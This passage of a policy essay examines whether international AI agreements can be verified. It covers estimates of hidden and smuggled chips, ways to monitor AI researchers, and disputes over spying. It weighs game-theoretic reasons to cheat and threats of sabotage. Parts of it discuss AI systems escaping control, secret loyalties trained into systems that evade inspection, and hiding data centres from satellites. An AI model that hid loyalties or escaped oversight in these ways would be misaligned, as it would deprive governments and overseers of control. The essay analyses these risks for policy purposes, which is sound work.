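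*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the verification methods will be ready in one or two years. Alexander is describing a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China control AI jointly and pause its development for several years. He has also recommended grants to organisations building the equipment, so he may be inclined to optimism. The longer estimate seems safer, because engineers are still testing these methods on single racks and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

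### How many chips could stay hidden?

None of these checks covers chips the inspectors don't know about. Most published estimates of hidden computing power use H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip.

*How to Catch a GPU* starts with data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper assumes that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for.

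The last step of this calculation is a judgement. The paper uses the million as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster, and most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses. The ceiling is also uncertain, because knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites.

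A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a well-run agreement. The researcher says that nobody knows the real number. The guess includes AI chips that owners hid beforehand and ordinary gaming chips adapted for AI. The hidden stock should shrink over time because chips wear out and inspectors keep looking.

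The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimate of how much computing power China could hide. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its own part competently. The project's 80 per cent confidence interval is then 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In its scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029, so China could hide the equivalent of roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. One author's middle estimate is about 0.5 per cent, or a million chips.

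This estimate comes from a model with inputs that people had to choose, and members of the team had different intuitions about them. Alexander reports that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The 1.5 per cent they would miss is close to the top of the project's range, so his figure is near the project's bad case.

| Estimate | Hidden chips | Share of world total | Basis |
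|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Catch a GPU* | About 1 million, as a ceiling | 5% | A count, then a judgement about how many more chips investigators could trace |
| MIRI researcher | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents | 0.05 to 2.3% | A personal guess |
| AI Futures Project | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 0.1 to 1.4% | A model with inputs chosen by judgement |

The first two rows give shares of the world total around the end of 2025, and the third gives a share of the scenario's much larger total for 2029. The same share will mean many more chips if the world keeps building them.

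The AI Futures Project's estimate covers what China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The United States might still have good reason to suspect cheating, but suspicion alone did not end the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Hidden chips also need a building, electricity and cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the smaller ones. Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket.

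The number of buildings to check also grows quickly as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt.

The satellite test used buildings that nobody had tried to disguise, and the paper states that its figure of 10,000 relies on this one analysis. It does not rule out that a state actively hiding a site could keep 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, though it says 100,000 would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites than researchers with public images.

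A state could probably hide tens of thousands of chips, and might hide several hundred thousand if it spread them over many sites. Hiding a data centre as large as those of the leading companies would be much harder.

### Chips smuggled into China

Chip smuggling gives some evidence of how far people can evade limits on computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

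Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips in twelve cases from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

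Epoch AI then allowed for unnoticed smuggling by assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, partly because they detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. But it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If every allegation were true, 282,000 detected chips would imply about 350,000 smuggled chips at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2.8 million at 10 per cent. After discounting for false or exaggerated allegations, Epoch AI reached a middle estimate of 530,000.

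The second method starts with sellers in China, where journalists had found dozens. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, and got about 700,000 chips. The two results are reassuringly close, but they draw on some of the same news reports, and both depend on guesses about what reporters missed.

CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000. Epoch AI took much of its second method from CNAS, so the similarity between the two figures is weaker evidence for either than it seems.

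The smuggled share, about 3 per cent, is twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range for a covert project. That range could still be right, because hiding chips under an agreement would be harder than smuggling them has been. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only had to evade enforcement by America and its allies. Under an agreement, China would have promised to help with enforcement, and inspectors would track chips from the factory. Many smuggled chips are also probably in ordinary data centres that satellites can see.

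But the smuggling shows that sales records can be wrong about where chips are. A chip that a supplier lists at a data centre in Malaysia might be running in China, and investigators who had traced it only to its first owner would count it as found. To detect this, inspectors would have to visit the data centres and count the chips.

Inspectors would also have one advantage over the whaling commission, because they could seize a chip years after somebody hid it. When investigators catch a repeat smuggler, they often learn about earlier shipments, and chips from those shipments are probably still working. The whaling records were corrected in the 1990s, after the humpbacks missing from them had already been killed.

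### What could a hidden project achieve?

Whether 100,000 hidden chips matter depends partly on where an agreement sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals to prohibit training an AI system with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the hidden chips each achieve 40 per cent of that in practice and can all work together, they would reach the limits in the following times.

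| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 1 month |

A site just large enough for satellites to recognise could break the strictest limit in three days but would need eight years to break the loosest. A strict limit is therefore easier to break in secret, but it also leaves more distance between the first violation and a dangerous system.

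A covert project would also have to make progress on its own. In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, one two-hundredth of the roughly 100 million that the rest of the world uses for AI research. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculated that such a project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

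Some readers of the scenario found this hard to believe, because the leading companies are about a year away from superintelligence when the pause begins. The reply is that those companies would have reached it with hundreds of times as many chips. This makes sense if computing power is the main limit on research, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that experts disagree about how severe that limit is.

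One of the plan's authors estimates a roughly 20 per cent chance that, in the first ten years, a covert project will overtake the agreement or come close enough to force the other parties to act. This figure is an overall personal judgement, and it is hard to reconcile with Alexander's "more than a decade", so it presumably allows for projects that are larger or faster than the one in the scenario. The same author is more worried that the agreement will break down. A colleague puts the chance of it breaking down or seriously weakening in the same period at about 50 per cent.

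Any such estimate gets worse with time, because better algorithms let people train an equally capable system with fewer chips. If the requirement halved every year, a project that needs a million chips today would need about a thousand in ten years. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. New training methods that need less communication between sites would also make scattered chips more useful. Alexander expects an agreement between distrustful rivals to become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI. The plan therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

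### Watching the researchers

Some proposals would also restrict research, to slow the improvement in algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher examines how governments might check compliance with such restrictions. He cites an analysis of the new techniques behind the AI systems Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

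Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on a large system, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only in large training runs. A covert project might develop an idea on hidden chips and then need a big data centre to use it. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code for large training runs at declared sites and look for methods that nobody had published or approved. This would catch a cheat who used monitored chips for the large run, but not one who had enough hidden chips to do it in secret.

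Researchers are easier to monitor than experiments, at least for now. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI. Inspectors could interview them or work permanently inside the companies that employ them, much as American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. Making the research illegal might do more than any of these measures. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law. A ban works less well against a government that is itself breaking the agreement and can protect its researchers from prosecution.

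To detect covert state projects, Scher puts most hope in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He suggests secure reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers' families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also allow short-notice inspections anywhere, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But no member of that treaty has ever requested such an inspection, so the provision is little evidence that governments would act on a suspicion.

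A secret AI project could involve far fewer people than Biopreparat did. At the leak rates that Grimes calculated from American scandals, the chance that at least one of 500 insiders would talk within ten years is between 2 and 71 per cent. Most of Scher's other methods for finding covert projects, such as interviews, also rely on someone who knows about the project.

The number of insiders may fall much further. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project, which now needs both experts and chips, may then need only chips. Pasechnik knew what his institute was doing because the Soviet Union could not develop weapons without people like him. A state whose AI systems can do the research might need only a few technicians, who would not have to understand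 what the systems were working on.

Automation makes one kind of checking easier, because inspectors could read everything that an AI system doing research at a declared site writes. Few people would tolerate this for human employees. Developers could also try to keep systems with these abilities from spreading, by guarding them closely or not building them. Scher doubts that companies could protect them from a determined state, so this approach also works best if the agreement comes early.

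### The fear of spying

Daley doubts that better monitoring will necessarily make an agreement easier to reach, because monitoring also gives a rival a good deal of information. He considers a deal in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for military work.

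Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in weapons inspections, but Daley thinks that with AI it can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying hands over less data. Its rival is then less sure that the government is complying, and opponents of the deal use this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes spying more likely.

An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in limited data can also combine harmless reports with satellite images and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's plans. Governments would have to consider what future AI systems might find in the data their rivals had stored.

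Verification engineers reply that inspectors do not need to see most of this. Amodo wants the parties to agree on a few narrow claims, for example that certain chips are running existing systems and not training new ones. The operator would prove each claim without handing over the system, its training data or customer data. The hashing proposal has the same purpose.

Daley wants something similar, which he calls filterability. He wants an agreement to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors took and kept. He mentions recent work that reduced such leaks in six limited tasks. But nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state, and the rules for inspectors would not restrain each country's spies.

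The AI Futures Project's scenario deals with part of the problem by having companies publish all their training code and algorithms, though not the finished AI systems. A spy would then learn less from an inspection, but a covert project could read the publications too. By one author's estimate, 38 per cent of the world's progress would leak to covert projects in a usable form. Strict secrecy would cut this to 7 per cent, but outside experts would then learn almost nothing that would help them judge whether the official projects were safe.

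The MIRI researcher who guessed at the number of hidden chips thinks the obstacle is mainly political. On this view, leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept very intrusive inspections and threaten to destroy the data centres of anyone who refused. Such leaders might well go further than any government has. But both sides would have to come to this belief at about the same time, and a threat doesn't remove a government's reason for refusing inspections, as Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors showed.

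The engineers' methods reduce the risk of spying mostly at declared sites. They help much less with the search for hidden sites, because a rival's inspectors would want to enter military bases and other places that have nothing to do with AI. Hashes would not have got British and American visitors into the Soviet army's laboratories, for example. Daley's argument is therefore strongest for hidden chips, which are also the hardest to count.

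For those sites, governments can fall back on methods that need no permission. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power while officials prepare measures that would need China's cooperation. Monitoring without permission avoids arguments over access, but it works best for large sites, and each government must rely on secret evidence that others cannot check, as the United States did when it accused the Soviet Union in 1984.

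Daley suggests that scientists from rival countries test the methods together before governments commit to positions. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent when it worked out how to detect nuclear tests long before governments agreed to ban them all. That took two decades, and Daley thinks AI will need short, repeated trials that could begin unofficially. Some of the engineering has begun, but Amodo still needs governments and companies to tell it which claims they most want to check.

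## Can an agreement to put off a decision about AI be checked?

Counting chips would help check a promise not to build superintelligence. It would help much less with other decisions about AI that rivals might agree to put off, such as who may settle space or what rights AI systems should have. The table compares five such decisions.

| Decision to put off | What a breach would look like | Who could see it | Could anyone undo it? |
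|---|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | A forbidden training run, or AI systems improving their successors at a hidden site | Satellites and inspectors if the site is large, perhaps only insiders if it is small | Probably not, if the system gives its owner a decisive lead or escapes control |
| Handing government or military authority to AI | A law or order giving an AI system the final say, or officials who approve whatever it recommends | Everyone, if it is a public law; only insiders, if it is a secret order or a habit | Yes at first, but less easily once the state depends on the system |
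| Fixing the values or loyalties of powerful systems | Training a system to serve one leader or creed and to resist later changes | The people who train it, and perhaps auditors who watch them | Yes, by retraining, if somebody notices while people still control the system |
| Claiming resources in space | A public claim, or probes leaving to occupy territory | Everyone, for a claim; countries that track launches, for probes | A government can withdraw a claim but probably can't recall distant probes |
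| Settling the legal status of digital minds | A new law, or companies creating and deleting such minds without one | Everyone, for a law; mostly the companies, for what happens in their data centres | A parliament can repeal a law, but nobody can undo suffering |

Governments would find it hard to make claims in space or pass laws about digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own) in secret. A claim is of no use to its owner until other countries hear of it, and an AI system can't use a right that no court knows about. A government that broke its promise to wait would therefore have to do so openly, and the other parties could respond.

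The physical side of these decisions is easier to hide. Many countries could see a large rocket leave Earth, but they might miss a small probe launched from a base on an asteroid. A company could run huge numbers of digital minds in an ordinary data centre, and an agreement that covered only laws would not restrict this. Negotiators may not be ready to discuss space. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project left its ideas about auctioning galaxies out of the main text of its scenario because it feared they would alienate policymakers in Washington.

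Values and loyalties may be the hardest to check. The UN's scientific advisers point out that computing power is easier to monitor than data and algorithms, but a system's loyalties depend on data and algorithms. Two systems trained on the same chips for the same number of days could have different loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A government could build in such a loyalty while promising to leave the question of values open, and inspectors who counted its chips would not detect it.

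Companies could make this harder by publishing all their research on how they train AI systems. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI testing organisation METR, favours full publication but calls it "a very tall order". Companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited arrangement relying on outside auditors. They would probably need to watch the training itself, because tests of the finished system might miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

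### What counts as handing authority to AI?

Authority can pass to AI without anyone deciding that it should. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this might happen. Companies and armies that let AI make decisions get ahead of those that don't, so the others follow. The systems soon work too fast for people to supervise, and people lose the skills needed to take over again. Eventually, turning the systems off becomes impractical. Each step looks sensible at the time, so an inspector may not find a moment of handover.

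Leading AI executives argued about such a handover in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think people will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view compare the handover to the adoption of self-driving cars, saying it makes little sense for people to keep driving once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

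Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

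Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He also said the Axios article had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by the article. Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric.

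If so, they could probably all support a promise not to let AI govern. They would find it harder to agree on cases between performing a task and governing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources using their own criteria for what to reward in people. A finance ministry that adopted such a system could describe it as a way to calculate benefits, while a rival could call it a handover of power over the economy.

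Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. A country can wait for that only if it can tell what its adversaries have deployed. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates the chances of checking rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still limited after five years of serious effort. Over the same five years, it forecasts that rules for data centres will go from uncheckable to checkable. A drone that waits for a person's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner might be able to turn one into the other with a software update.

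Even the Plan A scenario only postpones the handover. Around 2040, once people are very certain that AI systems are aligned, they give those systems what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents still set policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Each country would want to know whether its rival's system would really refuse such an order, which raises the problem of hidden loyalties again.

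### Catching a breach in time

Checking protects the honest side only if it works quickly enough:

detection lag + response time < time to an irreversible advantage

The response time starts when the other parties have evidence they will act on and ends when they have stopped the cheat or caught up. The time to an irreversible advantage starts when the violation begins and ends when nothing the other parties do can make a difference.

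If a hidden project did research ten times as fast as people do now, it would make twenty years of progress in two years, while the side that kept the agreement made none. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a factor of ten as modest. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

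A slow response adds to the damage. Yeltsin banned the Soviet germ weapons work two and a half years after Pasechnik defected. If a hidden AI project ran for a year before anyone detected it, and other governments took as long to stop it as they did with the Soviet programme, it would run for three and a half years. At ten times the normal speed of research, it would make 35 years of progress in that time.

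Detection took far longer in the Soviet cases, about 15 years for the weapons and 45 for the whales. But neither violation gave Moscow the power to stop others from repairing some of the damage. Western governments paid to convert former weapons laboratories, biologists corrected the catch records, and some humpback populations partly recovered. Other harm, such as the near-loss of the right whales in the eastern North Pacific, may be permanent. The countries Moscow had deceived were still as free to act in the 1990s as before, but a country that discovered a rival's superintelligence after 15 years might have lost that freedom.

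The factor of ten is an assumption, and a hidden project with few chips might need more than a decade, as in the AI Futures Project's calculation. If the advantage became irreversible after 12 years, inspectors could take nine years to find the project and governments another two and a half to stop it, and they would still be in time. If it became irreversible after two years, a response as slow as the one to Pasechnik would fail even if inspectors found the project on its first day.

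The honest side can also improve its chances by keeping the means to catch up. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that the plan lets computing power grow while heavily limiting progress in algorithms, because algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects. If China cheated with a small hidden cluster, the United States could restart its own research on far more chips.

But those chips would also make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous, because both countries could then race much faster than before. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi writes that Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, is worried about this "dry tinder".

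The time available to undo a breach would differ for the other decisions. Astronomers might spot departing probes within hours, but other countries might have only weeks to catch them. A parliament could still repeal a law on digital minds years later, unless the law gave those minds enough votes to block the repeal.

### Does an uncheckable promise restrain only the honest side?

Suppose that two rival governments would each gain by going ahead alone, and that neither can see what the other is doing. A government willing to cheat will sign an agreement to wait and then go ahead anyway, because it loses nothing by signing. The agreement therefore changes only the behaviour of a government that keeps its word. That government waits and ends up worse off, because without an agreement it would at least have been on its guard.

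Hendrycks and colleagues reach a slightly different conclusion. They call a moratorium without verification "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly predicts that agreements will have little effect on governments if nobody can detect cheating. If they are right, a promise that can't be checked restrains nobody, so it is useless but does little harm. The Soviet cases support the more pessimistic argument, because the United States did destroy its germ weapons and Australian whalers did keep to their humpback quotas.

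How much a government must trust its rival depends on what it stands to lose. Let B be what it gains if both sides wait, compared with having no agreement, and H the harm it suffers if it waits while its rival cheats. If q is the chance that the rival will cheat, signing makes sense when

(1 − q) × B > q × H, which means q < B / (B + H)

If a government gains 10 units from mutual restraint and loses 100 if its rival cheats, it should sign only if the chance of cheating is below about 9 per cent. Few governments trust their rivals that much. A few years without detected cheating would not help enough either. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of being detected each year, five such years lower the estimated chance that the rival is cheating from 30 per cent only to about 20 per cent. But if the government loses just 1 unit when its rival cheats, signing makes sense even if the chance of cheating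 is 90 per cent.

### When being cheated costs little

Nixon had already renounced germ weapons when the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so the treaty did not require the United States to give up anything it still wanted, and Soviet cheating did the country little harm.

This was partly luck, because the Soviet Union never fought the war it was preparing for. If it had used the weapons in Europe, Western soldiers and civilians would have had little protection against them. American officials were right that the United States did not need germ weapons, but they had not shown that a Soviet arsenal would be harmless.

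Some decisions about AI resemble the American choice. A country that thinks it would be foolish to give AI systems the vote has little to lose if a rival does so first. It can promise to wait without much checking that the rival is waiting too, and the promise may make it harder for a later government to change course in a hurry. But if a rival secretly built superintelligence and kept control of it, a country that had waited could lose almost everything.

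### When the cheat fears the technology too

A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would gain nothing by building it in secret. In the cheating model, G would be negative, so the government would keep its promise even if nobody was checking.

This works only if every leader who could start a project is afraid enough. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

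Fear of superintelligence would also fade if a pause succeeded. The main purpose of a pause is to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe. As they make progress, cheating becomes less dangerous for the cheat and therefore more tempting. Fear would deter cheating least towards the end of the agreement, when a hidden project would have had the most time to grow.

Some people do not fear superintelligence. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes, finds Plan A implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. A leader who agreed with Lee would neither fear the technology much nor expect to gain a great deal from it. The most dangerous leader would expect to gain a great deal and dismiss the risk.

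### Replacing a vague promise with a precise one

When a promise can't be checked directly, governments can sometimes replace it with a rule that inspectors can check. A promise not to build superintelligence could become a rule that all advanced chips must stay in inspected data centres. A promise not to hand military authority to AI could become a rule that two officers must approve every missile launch, with foreign observers at military exercises. A promise to leave space unclaimed could become a rule that governments must announce each launch and let others inspect the cargo.

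A precise rule covers less than the promise it replaces, so the two officers might approve whatever the AI recommended and the observers would see nothing wrong. The minimum length for sperm whales was also easy to state and measure, but Japanese whalers apparently met it by exaggerating the lengths of the whales they caught.

New technology also creates cases the drafters did not foresee. The Plan A scenario gives an example set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Everyone can see the discovery because the agreement makes research public. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and yell at each other until both countries agree to a ban.

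*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that this is not a procedure for settling disputes. Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's AI computers but would lose its own as a result. The critique predicts that governments will avoid such a deal unless they know what happens between a failed phone call and that destruction. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement with open research would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better structure.

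The objection is good. Both sides already had the facts and disagreed about whether the new method was dangerous, so more monitoring would not have settled the dispute. The author's reply is also reasonable, since two governments that can see the same research at least know what they are arguing about.

According to the same critique, ordinary people could not check whether Plan A's promise of privacy was being kept. The monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to almost everything that people did with AI. The plan would allow companies not to record customers' requests, but would guarantee this on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. In the critique's view, the plan has elaborate measures to stop the two governments from cheating each other, but few to make them respect their citizens' privacy.

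### Sharing the gains before anyone wins

Rivals could also reduce the temptation to cheat by agreeing in advance to share what the technology brings. The research group Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works out when such a deal is possible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work people can.)

In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. If they race, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Both governments value resources on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 to 100 units is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. If each has an even chance of winning, the race is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each 5,000.

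The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to make it indifferent between the deal and the race. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning the race | Surplus, as a share of the total | Smallest share the leader would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 37% | 63% |
| 99% | 9% | 91% |

Waiting therefore reduces the surplus even if nobody knows which side will benefit. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will give one side or the other a 90 per cent chance of winning. Each side is equally likely to be favoured, so its expected chance is still 50 per cent, but the surplus will fall from 98 to 60 per cent either way. Forethought proves that waiting can never increase the expected surplus if both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally.

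This is an argument against deferring everything. The two countries might sensibly put off building superintelligence, but they should settle how to share its benefits while either could still lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse made the same point less formally.

A sharing deal would also make it easier to keep the promise to wait. If the deferral ends in a race at even odds, a secret head start is worthwhile if it raises a country's chance of winning above 50 per cent. Under a sharing deal, the country is guaranteed a half share, which it forfeits if it cheats and fails. On the logarithmic scale, cheating is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 92.5 per cent.

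The result depends heavily on that scale. A government that wanted 10,000 units exactly twice as much as 5,000 would still cheat if its chance of success were above 50 per cent. The result also depends on the government expecting to lose its share if it cheats and fails, so somebody has to detect the attempt and punish it.

The two sides may not agree on the odds of winning either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China's leaders think they are losing. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, while China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. If each government thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, each will demand 63 per cent of the total, so no split can satisfy both.

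An agreement signed early can still be broken later. Forethought argues that rivals could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, but only if they can see each other's strength, value future cooperation and know that no single breach will be decisive. It concedes that the technologies that would let one side pull ahead might be easy to accumulate in secret.

Even lawful growth could upset the balance. *Introducing Plan A* points out that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* is a shorter version of the argument, and one of its readers objects that powerful countries have often broken their promises once they no longer needed the other side.

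Forethought suggests several ways to bind the stronger party, including a jointly built military force controlled by AI systems that both sides helped design. The two sides would have to hand military authority to AI, which is one of the decisions they might have agreed to put off. They would also have to be sure that neither had built a secret loyalty into the systems.

A more modest option is to agree for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. A deal about AI could likewise cover only the resources that countries expect to use within 20 years.

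But an end date gives each side a reason to cheat, because it wants to be in the stronger position when talks resume. If both expect a race in the last few years, each has a reason to start a little earlier. Agreements can also end sooner than planned. *Introducing Plan A* cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, as a reason not to rely on a long pause.

### Threatening sabotage

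Governments that can't rely on promises might threaten to wreck a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on a rival's AI project, then secretly corrupt its training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's power and cooling systems with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government that expected these attacks would see little point in racing for dominance.

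They argue that no state could protect a leading project for long. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

Sabotage could shorten the response time from years to days, but it would not speed up detection, because a government can't attack a project it hasn't found. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily reveal undeclared data centres. That is probably true of the largest, but a covert project might use smaller sites that look like ordinary buildings. The researchers also want inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spying and don't attack harmless data centres, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Sabotage is therefore more useful for enforcing a checkable agreement than as a substitute for the checks.

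False alarms are another danger. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, and that both sides know this. By contrast, the evidence of an AI breach might be the majority opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. A country could also use an alleged breach as an excuse for conflict. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain from a conflict that destroyed both countries' computers.

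*To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls this kind of deterrence unrealistic and argues that the AI race increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. A government that feared such a strike would want to scatter and hide its computers, even if it had kept the agreement. Inspectors would then find it harder to tell whether a country was cheating.

The threat is also of little use for most of the other decisions in the table. Bombing a data centre would not bring back a probe that had left the Solar System, or remove a secret loyalty from copies of an AI system already running elsewhere.
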